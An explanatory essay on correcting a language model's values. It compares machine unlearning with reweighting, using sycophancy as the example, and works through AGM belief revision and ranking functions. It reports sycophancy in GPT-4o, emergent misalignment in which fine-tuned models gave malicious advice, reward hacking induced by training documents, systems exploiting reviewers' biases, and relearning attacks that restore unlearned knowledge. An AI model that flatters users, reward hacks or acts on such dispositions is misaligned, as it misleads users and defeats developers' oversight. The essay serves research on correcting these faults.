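# Erasing or reweighting what a model has learned when correcting its values

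## What correcting a model's values involves

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of text and, later, on ratings of its own answers, rather than by following rules written by programmers. Training can also give a model tendencies its developers did not want, such as agreeing with whatever a user says. Developers can try to correct such a tendency in a finished model in two ways. They can try to delete the learned content behind it, which is called machine unlearning, or they can leave the content in place and change how strongly it influences behaviour, which is called reweighting.

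Erasing and reweighting both act on the model's neural network, a very large number of simple processing units arranged in layers, each layer passing its results to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "weight" to mean the strength of one connection between units. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Large models have billions of weights, which normally stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the numbers the units take on as the network processes a particular input, so they differ from one question to the next. What a model has learned is spread over many of its weights, and the activations show which part of it is in use at a given moment. Reweighting means changing how strongly a piece of learned content influences behaviour. The term does not refer to changing weights in general, which nearly every lasting correction does,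 including erasure.

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text and picks up most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with ideal answers. In preference training, the developer has the model write responses, scores them, and updates the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The scores come from reward signals, which may track whether an answer is correct, safe, or liked by users.

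OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure at this last stage. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

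### Knowledge, capability and value

Suppose a model tends to flatter users and can also state, if asked, that users rate flattering answers higher. The fact about ratings is part of the model's knowledge, which here means anything it can state or do when a prompt or some training induces it to, whether or not it normally does. Knowledge includes capabilities, the things a model can do, such as composing a convincing compliment. The tendency to flatter is a value, or disposition, which means a stable tendency to favour some actions or reasons over others. "Value" in this sense implies nothing about feelings or convictions.

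Researchers have begun to measure what a system can do separately from what it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws this contrast. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) covers four such tendencies, among them risk aversion and a readiness to make claims about matters outside one's competence, and reports that systems with similar capabilities differ in these tendencies enough to change their task performance in predictable ways. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, a study of flattery, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) ruled out ignorance by using only questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. If such a model answers 6 to 18 − 12, but changes its answer to 5 after a user suggests 5, the fault lies in how it uses its knowledge.

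The knowledge in the example is only roughly true. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that confirms their mistake to one that corrects it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how far each answer in three existing collections of human judgements validated the user. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers, 8.6 among people voting on an open website and 1.5 among annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three collections, and the gap was often widest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

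In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), about 400 people discussed policy questions or revised emails with one of four versions of the same model. Participants found the version instructed to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But the two versions instructed to flatter were rated no higher than the default, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. These results support only the narrower claim that some raters in some settings give lower ratings to an assistant that disagrees with them.

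A developer who wants the model to stop flattering users could remove its knowledge that users rate flattery highly, or change what the model does with that knowledge. Removing it may well not be enough. Preference training made flattering answers more likely by rewarding them, which doesn't require the model to draw on a fact about ratings when it answers, so the model could keep flattering users without that knowledge. Removal would also make the model worse at explaining why satisfaction scores can mislead. Making the model give less weight to user approval, or more to accuracy, targets the behaviour directly but leaves in the model whatever made flattery possible.

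*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) gives some reason to think that one form of sycophancy, deference to a user's false factual claims, is a problem of how much weight the model gives the user's word. The models tested also adopted false claims from experts, reference works and lookup tools, and did so more readily when the source seemed more reliable. When a user and a trusted source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly went with the source. On this reading, the model is usefully revising its answer in light of new information but gives the user's bare assertion more weight than the evidence warrants.

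They then tried removing the deference. In each of two small open models, they identified 1,000 weights that supported it, about one in ten million, and set them to zero. Deference fell and general performance held up, but the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources when their first answer was wrong. The weights had been chosen without using any such cases, but they were part of something both behaviours relied on.

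Knowledge and values are not cleanly separate, though, because a change in what a model has learned about itself can amount to a change in its values. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means scoring well by means the developers did not intend. The documents discussed the behaviour but did not demonstrate it. In one of the more capable models, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%, while documents describing a Claude that never reward hacks lowered it to 3.5%. These effects mostly shrank under realistic further training.

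### What "gone" can mean

When a developer reports that something is gone from a model, the claim may concern outputs, activations or weights. Content is absent from outputs when the model does not produce it in answer to ordinary prompts. It is absent from activations when it cannbe detected in the model's internal values while the model handles a prompt that used to call it up. It is absent from weights when clever prompting, tampering with activations and further training recover it no more easily than they would produce it in a model that never learned it. Content can be absent from activations but still stored in the weights, because the network computes its activations afresh for every input and ordinary inputs may no longer activate that content.

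For example, when OpenAI repaired GPT-4o, it first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, which changed the model's outputs but not its weights. The next day, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which had different weights. This was possible only because a copy without the fault existed.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar ranking and matches each level to a type of attacker. Behavioural suppression works against someone who can only send prompts and does not search hard for a way round. Representation-level attenuation, which weakens the internal traces without removing them, makes attacks harder for someone who also knows the model's design or the procedure the developer applied. Only true forgetting, where the model matches one trained from scratch without the data,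 protects against someone who has the weights.

Erasing information from a model, in the strict sense, means changing the model so that the information can no longer be recovered from its weights. Suppression leaves the information in the weights but keeps it out of the outputs. According to *SoK* (2025), developers can apply suppression to the input, the hidden activations, or the final scores from which the model picks its next word. The survey treats suppression as the pragmatic choice because thorough removal is hard to carry out and harder to guarantee.

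Unlearning is training meant to make a finished model lose chosen knowledge or behaviour. The developer assembles a forget set, which contains the data whose effect should be removed, and a retain set, on which the model must keep performing well. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal result as the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. Retraining a large model from scratch costs too much, so practical methods adjust the existing weights to approximate that result. Model editing, a related technique, replaces a fact with a specified new one, whereas unlearning need not supply a replacement.

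A forget set for the fact about ratings can simply contain passages that state it. The model learned its tendency to flatter from many scored answers rather than from passages like these, so a developer has to write or collect samples of flattering behaviour to represent it. Qiu and colleagues describe the same step for other abstract targets, such as biases.

A relearning attack is brief further training that brings back what unlearning seemed to remove. It can also test whether unlearning removed the knowledge from the model's weights. If training on a few facts restores others that the training text neither contained nor implied, those other facts must still have been in the weights.

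Steering, by contrast, usually leaves the weights alone. A researcher records a model's activations on flattering answers and on answers without flattery, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction associated with flattery. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model runs should make flattery more frequent, and subtracting it should make flattery rarer. Vennemeyer and colleagues built separate directions for agreeing with false claims and for praising the user, and found that steering along one hardly changed the other behaviour. "Flattery" therefore covers at least two dispositions, and correcting one can leave the other unchanged.

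### Emergent misalignment

Much of the evidence on correcting values comes from models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the rate was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. It adds that the effect largely disappeared when the same code was framed as material for a security course, so the code alone cannot explain it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect from bad advice on health, law and car maintenance.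 A model trained on wrong car advice proposed robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from a mere weakening of refusals and calls the reason for its breadth contested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping the fine-tuning early mostly avoided it. These models are useful for studying corrections because researchers can compare them with the versions from before the damage. However, a disposition instilled by a few thousand examples may be easier to remove than one that formed over the whole of training.

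### Misuse and a model's own disposition

How completely content must be removed from a model depends on who would want it back. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish misuse from misalignment by which party is the adversary. In misuse, a person deliberately has the system do harm, such as helping with a cyberattack. In misalignment, the system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and "knowingly" here is broad enough to include a learned bias. Against misuse, developers try to keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors. Shah and colleagues list unlearning as one way to do this, ideal in principle but so far technically elusive. Against misalignment, they look first to better oversight and training, then to monitoring and access controls that limit the damage if training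 fails.

When a correction targets dangerous knowledge, someone has a motive to undo it. If the developer has published the model's weights, that person also has the means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall such a model and that its safeguards are easier to remove. Keeping the knowledge out of the model's outputs then gives little protection. A tendency to flatter does its harm in ordinary use, to people who are not trying to bring it out, so a correction that holds in ordinary use and survives later training prevents most of that harm. An attacker who wants a flattering model can train one without recovering the tendency from this one.

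The two problems interfere with each other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for aligning models plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model can also misuse its own knowledge. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a system with unintended goals could exploit the known biases of human reviewers to earn higher scores. This resembles the flattery example, except that the behavior here serves the system's unintended goals.

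One argument for erasing what a model has learned is that content left in the weights stays available to anyone who obtains them, and to the model itself if it turns out to have a bad disposition. A model that has really lost the content cannot use it, whatever its values are.

The same paper can also support reweighting. Barez and colleagues argue that a model's values emerge from its broader knowledge and capabilities, so removing selected pieces cannot reliably change them. Much of what a developer might remove also has good uses, and it is hard to tell where a topic ends. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) argues that deleting all of high-school chemistry to prevent dangerous answers would probably remove too much.

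## Removing a belief in AGM theory: contraction, entrenchment and recovery

Removing a belief can require removing others that together imply it. Gärdenfors, in *Belief Revision*, gives the example of a database with four statements: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white. If the bird turns out to be black, deleting "the bird is white" is not enough, because the four statements still imply it. At least one of them must also be removed, and logic does not determine which. Someone who gives up the claim about European swans must also decide whether to keep a weaker version, such as "all European swans except the one in the trap are white".

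AGM theory is a formal account of such choices, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who set it out in *On the logic of theory change* in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the wider study of belief revision grew out of computer scientists' work on updating databases and philosophers' work on rational belief change. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors had studied how belief change relates to conditional sentences. The theory describes an ideal reasoner whose beliefs are sentences. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, write that such an agent removes a belief when it needs to "unlearn" it, but their use of the word is not evidence about machine unlearning. A neural network does not keep a list of sentences, and nothing in the theory shows that networks follow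 it, so the parallels with language models below are only illustrations.

### Belief sets and three kinds of change

A belief set K is a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it, so K = Cn(K), where Cn(A) stands for all the logical consequences of a set A. Someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* therefore also believes that Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it, along with infinitely many other consequences that nobody has thought of. The philosopher Isaac Levi, whose work in the 1970s supplied much of the framework, took a belief set to contain what a person is committed to believing, which is more than the person actually believes.

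Expansion adds a sentence a and removes nothing: K + a = Cn(K ∪ {a}). If a contradicts K, the result contains every sentence in the language, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Contraction, written K ÷ a, removes a and enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it, without adding anything, even the negation ¬a. Someone who contracts by "the bird is white" ends up with no opinion on whether it is white. Revision, written K * a, adds a and removes enough old beliefs to keep the result consistent.

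The Levi identity builds revision out of the other two operations:

K * a = (K ÷ ¬a) + a

To accept that the bird is not white, the agent stops believing that it is white and then adds the new belief. Adding the belief is trivial, so the hard part of revision is contraction, the removal of the old one. The Harper identity defines contraction in terms of revision: K ÷ a = K ∩ (K * ¬a). An agent that gives up the belief a keeps only the beliefs it holds now and would still hold after learning that a is false. Of the two operations, contraction is closer to unlearning and revision to model editing.

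### The six contraction postulates

A rational contraction must satisfy six basic postulates. In the table, ∈ means "is in", ∉ means "is not in", ⊆ means "is contained in", and Cn(∅) is the set of logical truths.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ a = Cn(K ÷ a) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | If a ∉ Cn(∅), then a ∉ Cn(K ÷ a) | Unless a is a logical truth, it goes. |
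| Inclusion | K ÷ a ⊆ K | Nothing new comes in. |
| Vacuity | If a ∉ Cn(K), then K ÷ a = K | If the agent did not believe a, nothing changes. |
| Extensionality | If (a ↔ b) ∈ Cn(∅), then K ÷ a = K ÷ b | Logically equivalent sentences get the same treatment. |
| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ a) + a | Removing a and adding it back restores every original belief. |

Critics have questioned some of the simpler-looking postulates too. Success requires that an agent be able to give up any belief that is not a logical truth, but real people have some that nothing would make them give up. Inclusion allows no new beliefs in the result, but people usually stop believing something because they have learned something else, which arguably belongs there. Recovery, however, is the only postulate that limits what else an agent loses when it gives up a belief. An agent could satisfy the other five by discarding everything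 except logical truths each time.

The flattery example from the previous section shows how much the postulates leave open. Let p be "users rate flattery higher" and q be "the assistant should flatter them". An agent believes both, so its belief set K also contains "if p then q". Suppose it has to give up q. Exactly two subsets of K are as large as they can be without implying q. One contains p but not "if p then q", and the other contains "if p then q" but not p. The agent can't keep both, because it could then infer q again.

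Belief revision theorists call these largest safe parts remainders. In partial meet contraction, the agent selects the remainders it considers best and keeps only what they have in common. The central theorem of the 1985 paper is that an operation on a belief set satisfies all six postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction.

An agent keeps too much if it always selects a single remainder, and too little if it always selects all of them. In the first case, if it uses the Levi identity to accept a sentence it had disbelieved, it ends up with an opinion on every question, including those on which it had none before. In the second, the same kind of revision leaves it believing only the new sentence and its consequences. An agent that selects all the remainders would lose both the fact and the rule in the flattery case.

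### Entrenchment

Gärdenfors proposed that an agent should give up the beliefs that are least useful to it in inquiry and deliberation. A law of nature explains more than a single observation, so in a conflict the observation should usually go. He called this ordering epistemic entrenchment. Write a ≤ b if b is at least as entrenched as a, and a < b if b is strictly more entrenched. The ordering has to satisfy five postulates:

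- Transitivity: if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c.
- Dominance: if a implies b, then a ≤ b. An agent that gave up b would have to give up a as well, so giving up a alone is the smaller loss.
- Conjunctiveness: a ≤ (a ∧ b) or b ≤ (a ∧ b), where ∧ means "and". To give up "a and b", an agent has to give up at least one of the two. Together with Dominance, this makes a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part.
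- Minimality: if K is consistent, then a ∉ K if and only if a ≤ b for every b. Sentences the agent does not believe come at the bottom.
- Maximality: if b ≤ a for every b, then a is a logical truth. Nothing else can be at the top.

Given such an ordering, a simple test determines the contraction. With ∨ for "or":

b ∈ K ÷ a if and only if b ∈ K and either a < (a ∨ b) or a is a logical truth.

Leaving logical truths aside, b stays after contraction by a only if a is less entrenched than "a or b". Gärdenfors concedes that this comparison is somewhat counterintuitive, and one might expect the test to compare a with b directly. The test uses "a or b" because b is equivalent to the conjunction of two weaker claims, "a or b" and "if a then b". The conditional always stays, because "a, or if a then b" is a logical truth and so ranks above a. Therefore b stays if and only if "a or b" does.

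Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that contraction by this test satisfies the six basic postulates and two further ones about giving up conjunctions. They also proved the converse, that every contraction satisfying all eight comes from some entrenchment ordering. To find out which of two beliefs is less entrenched, one can contract by their conjunction and see which is removed. If both are removed, they are equally entrenched.

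### Giving up flattery, step by step

In the flattery example, we can give "p or q" rank 3, "if q then p" rank 2 and "if p then q" rank 1, with higher numbers for more entrenched beliefs. The theory uses only the order of these numbers. Apart from logical truths, every other belief in K is equivalent to a conjunction of some of these three and takes the rank of its lowest-ranked conjunct. The fact p is equivalent to "p or q" together with "if q then p", so it has rank 2. The belief q is equivalent to "p or q" together with "if p then q", so it has rank 1.

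To contract by q, the agent compares the rank of q, which is 1, with the rank of "q or b" for each belief b.

| Belief b | Rank of b | "q or b" amounts to | Rank of "q or b" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 1 | q | 1 | goes |
| p | 2 | p or q | 3 | stays |
| if p then q | 1 | if p then q | 1 | goes |
| if q then p | 2 | a logical truth | top | stays |
| p or q | 3 | p or q | 3 | stays |

The agent still believes that users rate flattery higher, but no longer believes that this is a reason to flatter them. Its remaining beliefs are exactly p and the consequences of p.

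Swapping the ranks of "p or q" and "if p then q" gives the first rank 1 and the second rank 3. Both p and q then have rank 1. The test for p compares q with "p or q", and both have rank 1, so the agent gives up the fact. The test for the rule compares 1 with 3, so the agent keeps the rule. This agent no longer believes that users rate flattery higher, but if it came to believe that again, it would conclude that it should flatter them. If "p or q" and "if p then q" had equal ranks, the agent would give up both the fact and the rule.

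The rank of p itself does not decide whether contraction by q keeps p. If we swap only the lower two of the original ranks, so that "if q then p" has 1 and "if p then q" has 2, then p falls to rank 1 and q rises to rank 2. Contraction by q still keeps p, because "p or q" has rank 3, which is higher than q's. The agent therefore gives up q even though it is more entrenched than p.

An instruction to remove q therefore doesn't determine whether the agent loses the fact or the rule. The ordering that decides this must be supplied separately, and Almeida and Casals note that AGM theory gives little guidance on how to obtain it from users, data or experts. They also report the objection that a single ranking of all beliefs can misrepresent how important a belief is when its importance varies with context. Belief-change theory has separate operations that raise or lower a belief's rank without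 removing it.

Treating the norm as a plain conditional is a simplification. In classical logic "if p then q" is true whenever q is true, so an agent that believes it should flatter users also believes "if it is Tuesday, flatter them". A real norm connects a circumstance to an action, and AGM theory has trouble with conditionals that express such connections. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hotel guest stops believing that the man next door is deaf, and so has reason to accept that practising the trumpet at midnight would keep the man awake. If such conditionals belonged to the belief set, giving up one belief would add another, which would violate Inclusion. Researchers who applied the theory to norms have had to modify it extensively. Governatori and Rotolo, for example, had to represent time explicitly in their model of legislation to handle retroactive laws.

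### The dispute over Recovery

If an agent believes b, it still believes "if a then b" after any AGM contraction by a. Recovery holds because adding a back then lets the agent infer b again. The best-known objections to Recovery also arise from the agent keeping this conditional.

Fermé, Garapa and colleagues (2024), in *Relevance, recovery and recuperation*, illustrate the appeal of the recovery postulate with a lost key. Someone feels in the usual pocket for a latchkey, doesn't find it and stops believing they have it. When they find it half a second later, it seems right that they should regain that belief and everything they gave up along with it.

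Recovery gives a less plausible result in the case of Cleopatra. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then reveals that the book is a historical novel, and the reader gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child. Later a reliable source reports that she did have a child, and the reader should now believe only that. But Recovery requires the contraction to keep the conditional "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which followed from the novel's claim about a son. The reader therefore regains the belief in a son and, by the same reasoning, the belief in a daughter, though the only evidence for either was a work of fiction.

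In another case, someone believes that George is a mass murderer and hence a criminal. New information makes them give up the belief that he is a criminal, so they must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. Then they learn that George is a shoplifter, which makes him a criminal. Their belief set still contains "if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer", so they must conclude that he is a mass murderer.

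An obvious repair is to replace Recovery with a principle that forbids only pointless losses. One such principle, core-retainment, lets an agent contracting by a drop b only if b helps to imply a, meaning that some subset of K does not imply a by itself but does once b is added. On belief sets, core-retainment is equivalent to Recovery given the other basic postulates, even though it looks weaker and easier to accept. The George case shows why. "If George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer" never helps to imply that he is a criminal, so an agent who stops believing he is a criminal must keep it under core-retainment. Anyone who rejects Recovery for belief sets must therefore accept some losses that core-retainment would count as unnecessary.

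The dispute over Recovery matters much less for revision than for removing a belief without replacing it. Gärdenfors shows that the Levi identity yields a revision satisfying all six basic revision postulates even if the contraction inside it violates Recovery. Once the agent accepts ¬a, the troublesome conditional "if a then b" follows from ¬a, whether or not the contraction kept it.

In AGM theory, if adding the removed belief back restores everything lost with it, that is a sign that the agent gave up no more than it had to. A developer trying to erase dangerous knowledge would count it as a failure if a small addition restored the rest, as in a relearning attack. The comparison is loose, because Recovery is a logical condition on belief sets, while relearning is tested by experiment.

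Almeida and Casals report that no weaker replacement for Recovery has won wide acceptance. In Sven Ove Hansson's descriptor revision, a newer approach, the agent chooses directly among the belief sets it could end up with rather than among remainders, and Recovery does not hold.

### Belief bases

Another way to avoid Recovery is to represent the agent's beliefs with a belief base, a set of sentences that the agent holds independently and that need not include their logical consequences. The agent still believes whatever follows from the base, but loses a derived belief once the base no longer implies it.

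The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an example adapted from Levi. An agent believes that a coin was tossed and that it landed heads. To consider whether the coin would have landed heads if tossed, the agent removes "the coin was tossed" and then adds it back as a supposition. The agent must also remove "it landed heads", because it implies that the coin was tossed. In a belief set, "if the coin was tossed, it landed heads" remains after the removal, so adding the toss back also restores "it landed heads". A base that contains only the two original beliefs and some unrelated background doesn't list that conditional separately, so the conditional is lost along with "it landed heads", and adding the toss back restores only the toss.

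Bases also distinguish agents that hold the same beliefs but would respond differently to a correction. Suppose one agent's base contains p ("users rate flattery higher") and q ("I should flatter users") as independent beliefs, while another's contains p and the rule "if p then q". Their belief sets are identical. If both give up p, the first still believes it should flatter users, but the second no longer has grounds to. This is one way to picture why deleting a model's knowledge of user ratings might leave its flattery intact if the flattery didn't depend on that knowledge.

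When contraction operates on a base, the result depends on how the agent's beliefs are divided into sentences. An agent whose base contains p and q as separate items can give up q and keep p. If its base contains only the single sentence "p and q", it loses both when it gives up q. Booth and Meyer, in *Belief Change*, describe this as the underlying disagreement between the two approaches. AGM theorists consider the particular wording of beliefs largely irrelevant, while defenders of bases hold that the chosen sentences are more basic than those that merely follow from them. A postulate called Relevance can still prevent needless losses when a base is contracted. It permits the loss of a belief only if adding that belief to some set between the contracted base and the original one would make that set imply the target. Given the other basic postulates, Relevance is equivalent to Recovery on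 belief sets but not on bases.

### Severe withdrawal

Rott and Pagnucco (1997), in *Severe Withdrawal (and Recovery)*, keep belief sets but change the test for which beliefs survive contraction. In severe withdrawal, again leaving logical truths aside, the agent compares each belief b directly with the target a and keeps b only if it is more entrenched (a < b).

They argue that severe withdrawal is more principled than AGM contraction because an agent that holds one thing in at least as high regard as another should treat the first no worse than the second. AGM contraction broke this rule in the flattery example when p had rank 1 and q had rank 2, since the agent gave up q but kept p. Severe withdrawal drops both and leaves only "p or q" and its consequences. Adding q back then restores q without p, so Recovery fails. Under the original ranks, where p outranked q, severe withdrawal and AGM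 contraction give the same result.

Severe withdrawal has a serious drawback called expulsiveness. For any two beliefs that are not logical truths, giving up at least one of them means losing the other as well. This follows from the test, because one of the two is always no more entrenched than the other and is lost when the other is given up. Suppose a scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief and keep the other. But if the belief about the car is less entrenched, she cannot stop believing that Shakespeare wrote the play without also giving up her belief about the car. Rott and Pagnucco call expulsiveness "the bitter pill we have to swallow" for the sake of their principles.

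They also show that each severe withdrawal has a matching AGM contraction that produces the same revisions, so again the two differ only in how they remove beliefs. The philosophers Sten Lindström and Wlodek Rabinowicz suggested treating the two as limits, with reasonable contractions falling between them. Fermé and colleagues develop one such operation, ring withdrawal.

The three operations differ in which new situations they admit as possible. The situations an agent already considers possible can be placed at the centre of a series of rings, with less plausible situations further out. To give up a, the agent must admit some situation in which a is false. AGM contraction admits only the nearest such situations. Severe withdrawal admits every situation at least as near as those, including ones in which a is true. Ring withdrawal admits every situation in the same ring as the nearest ones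 in which a is false, but none from the rings in between. It never removes more than severe withdrawal or less than AGM contraction. It does not satisfy Recovery in general, and it can let an agent give up either of two unrelated beliefs and keep the other.

### Kernel contraction

To remove a belief a, kernel contraction, which Hansson developed for belief bases, starts from the smallest sets of beliefs in the base that imply a, whereas partial meet contraction starts from the largest sets that do not. Each of these smallest sets, called kernels, would no longer imply a if any one of its beliefs were missing. An incision function selects at least one belief from every kernel, and the agent discards the selected beliefs. Booth and Meyer explain that discarding at least one belief from every kernel is necessary and sufficient for removing a.

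In the swan example, "the bird is white" has a single kernel containing all four statements, so one cut is enough, and the incision function selects which statement to cut. On belief bases, kernel contraction is more permissive than partial meet contraction, because it can discard a belief from a kernel that other cuts have already broken, even when that belief could safely have stayed. On belief sets, the two methods allow the same contractions once the agent adds back whatever follows from the remaining beliefs.

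To remove a belief that has several kernels, an agent must cut at least one sentence from each. Suppose its base contains two pairs of sentences. The first is "users rate flattery higher" and "if users rate flattery higher, flatter them". The second is "flattery keeps conversations going" and "if flattery keeps conversations going, flatter them". Each pair is a kernel for "flatter them". The agent could cut both rules or both facts. If it cut only the fact about ratings, it would still conclude from the second pair that it should flatter users.

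## Changing how firmly a belief, norm or preference is held

An agent can keep all its beliefs and still change the order in which it would give them up. John Cantwell studied such operations in 1997. Raising moves a belief up the entrenchment ordering, making the agent less ready to give it up, and lowering moves it down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such an operation can change how the agent responds to later information even if the belief set stays the same.

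An instruction to strengthen a belief has to specify by how much. One way is to choose a second belief as a reference point and raise the first to the same level. Hans Rott calls operators that need two sentences in this way two-dimensional. In revision by comparison, which Eduardo Fermé and Rott proposed in 2004, the agent accepts one sentence with at least as much plausibility as another. For example, an editor could tell a reporter to trust a new source at least as much as an old one, without putting a number on either. The result depends on how firmly the agent already holds the reference belief, so a weakly held reference ensures only weak acceptance of the other belief.

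### Ranking functions

Ranking functions, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced in 1988, measure firmness in numbers. Becker, Kern-Isberner and colleagues (2021), in *Forgetting Formulas and Signature Elements in Epistemic States*, define a ranking function κ as one that gives each possible situation a whole number, 0 or higher, with at least one situation at 0. The higher the number, the more strongly the agent disbelieves that the situation is the actual one. A sentence gets the lowest rank of any situation in which it is true:

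κ(a) = min{κ(w) : a is true in w}

The agent believes a if a is true in every situation at rank 0, or equivalently if κ(¬a) > 0. The number κ(¬a) is the rank of the most plausible situation in which a is false, so it measures how firmly the agent believes a.

In the flattery example, p is "users rate flattery higher" and q is "the assistant should flatter them". Let the situation where both are true have rank 0, "p, not q" rank 1, "q, not p" rank 2 and "neither" rank 3. The firmness of a belief is the lowest rank of any situation where it is false, so the agent believes p with firmness 2 and q with firmness 1. These values match the first entrenchment ordering in the earlier example.

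Adding 3 to the ranks of both situations in which q is false raises the firmness of q from 1 to 4. The ranks become 0, 4, 2 and 6, and the agent still believes the same things. But suppose it then learns that p and q are not both true. Under the original ranks, the lowest-ranked remaining situation is "p, not q", so the agent would stop believing that it should flatter users. Under the new ranks, it is "q, not p", so the agent would give up its belief about ratings and keep the norm.

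Probabilities also measure strength of belief, but they handle full belief badly. If an agent accepts a sentence by Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities, the sentence gets probability 1 and its negation gets 0. Accepting the negation later would require dividing by zero, so the agent can never change its mind. Rank 0 doesn't imply this certainty, so an agent can fully believe something at firmness 1 and later give it up.

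### Reversing a disposition with a chosen firmness

Spohn's rule for changing ranks, conditionalisation, takes a sentence a and a number n. The agent shifts all the situations in which a is true by the same amount, until the best of them has rank 0. It shifts all the others together until the best of them has rank n:

κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(a) if a is true in w

κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(¬a) + n if a is false in w

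We correct the flattering agent by conditionalising on ¬q with firmness n. Before the change, κ(¬q) is 1 and κ(q) is 0, so the rank of each situation without flattery falls by 1 and the rank of each situation with flattery rises by n.

| Situation | Before | After, with firmness n | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | 0 | n | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| p, not q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| q, not p | 2 | n + 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
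| neither | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When n = 0, the agent has no opinion about q, and the result is the contraction worked out earlier. When n is 1 or more, the agent's disposition reverses, and it believes that it should not flatter users. In every column the best situation without p has rank 2, so the agent still believes as firmly as before that users rate flattery higher.

The number n measures how much contrary evidence would undo the correction. Suppose each piece of evidence for flattery shifts the two groups of situations by one rank relative to each other. After n pieces the agent again has no opinion, and after n + 1 it again believes that it should flatter users. All four situations are then back at their original ranks. Conditionalising never changed the order within either group, so enough contrary evidence could restore the old state however large n was.

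How firmly the agent holds a correction also affects what else it gives up in a later conflict. Suppose the corrected agent believes that users rate flattery higher (p) and that the assistant should not flatter them (not q). It then comes to accept "if users rate flattery higher, the assistant should flatter them", which rules out "p, not q". At n = 1 the best remaining situation is "p and q", so the agent returns to flattery. At n = 3 it is "neither p nor q", so the agent keeps the correction but stops believing that users rate flattery higher. At n = 2 the two situations tie, and the agent loses its opinion on both questions. A very firm correction can therefore make the agent give up a true belief.

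### Changing a belief in small steps

AGM revision requires an agent to believe new information immediately. *Improvement operators* (2008), by Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez, drops this requirement. An improvement makes a sentence more plausible without forcing the agent to believe it, but repeating the improvement enough times will make the agent believe it. If each step moves the ranks by one, the first step towards "not q" changes the flattering agent's ranks from 0, 1, 2, 3 to 0, 0, 2, 2, leaving it with no opinion on q. The second changes them to 1, 0, 3, 2, and the agent now believes that it should not flatter. An agent that started with firmness 4 in q would need five steps.

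Konieczny and Pino Pérez worked with orderings of situations, so the numbers here are only one way to picture a step. *Decrement Operators in Belief Change* (2019) describes improvement as splitting an AGM revision into several steps. After enough steps, the agent believes what a single revision would have led it to believe. The paper bases decrement operators, which weaken a belief gradually, on the same idea.

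Eventual belief is guaranteed only if the gap to be closed is finite. *Ordinal Conditional Functions for Nearly Counterfactual Revision* (2016) allows infinite plausibility values, and then any finite number of finite improvements may fail to convince the agent. David Makinson's screened revision instead protects a set of core beliefs by having the agent reject any input that contradicts them. Either device would make both corrections and mistakes permanent against ordinary input.

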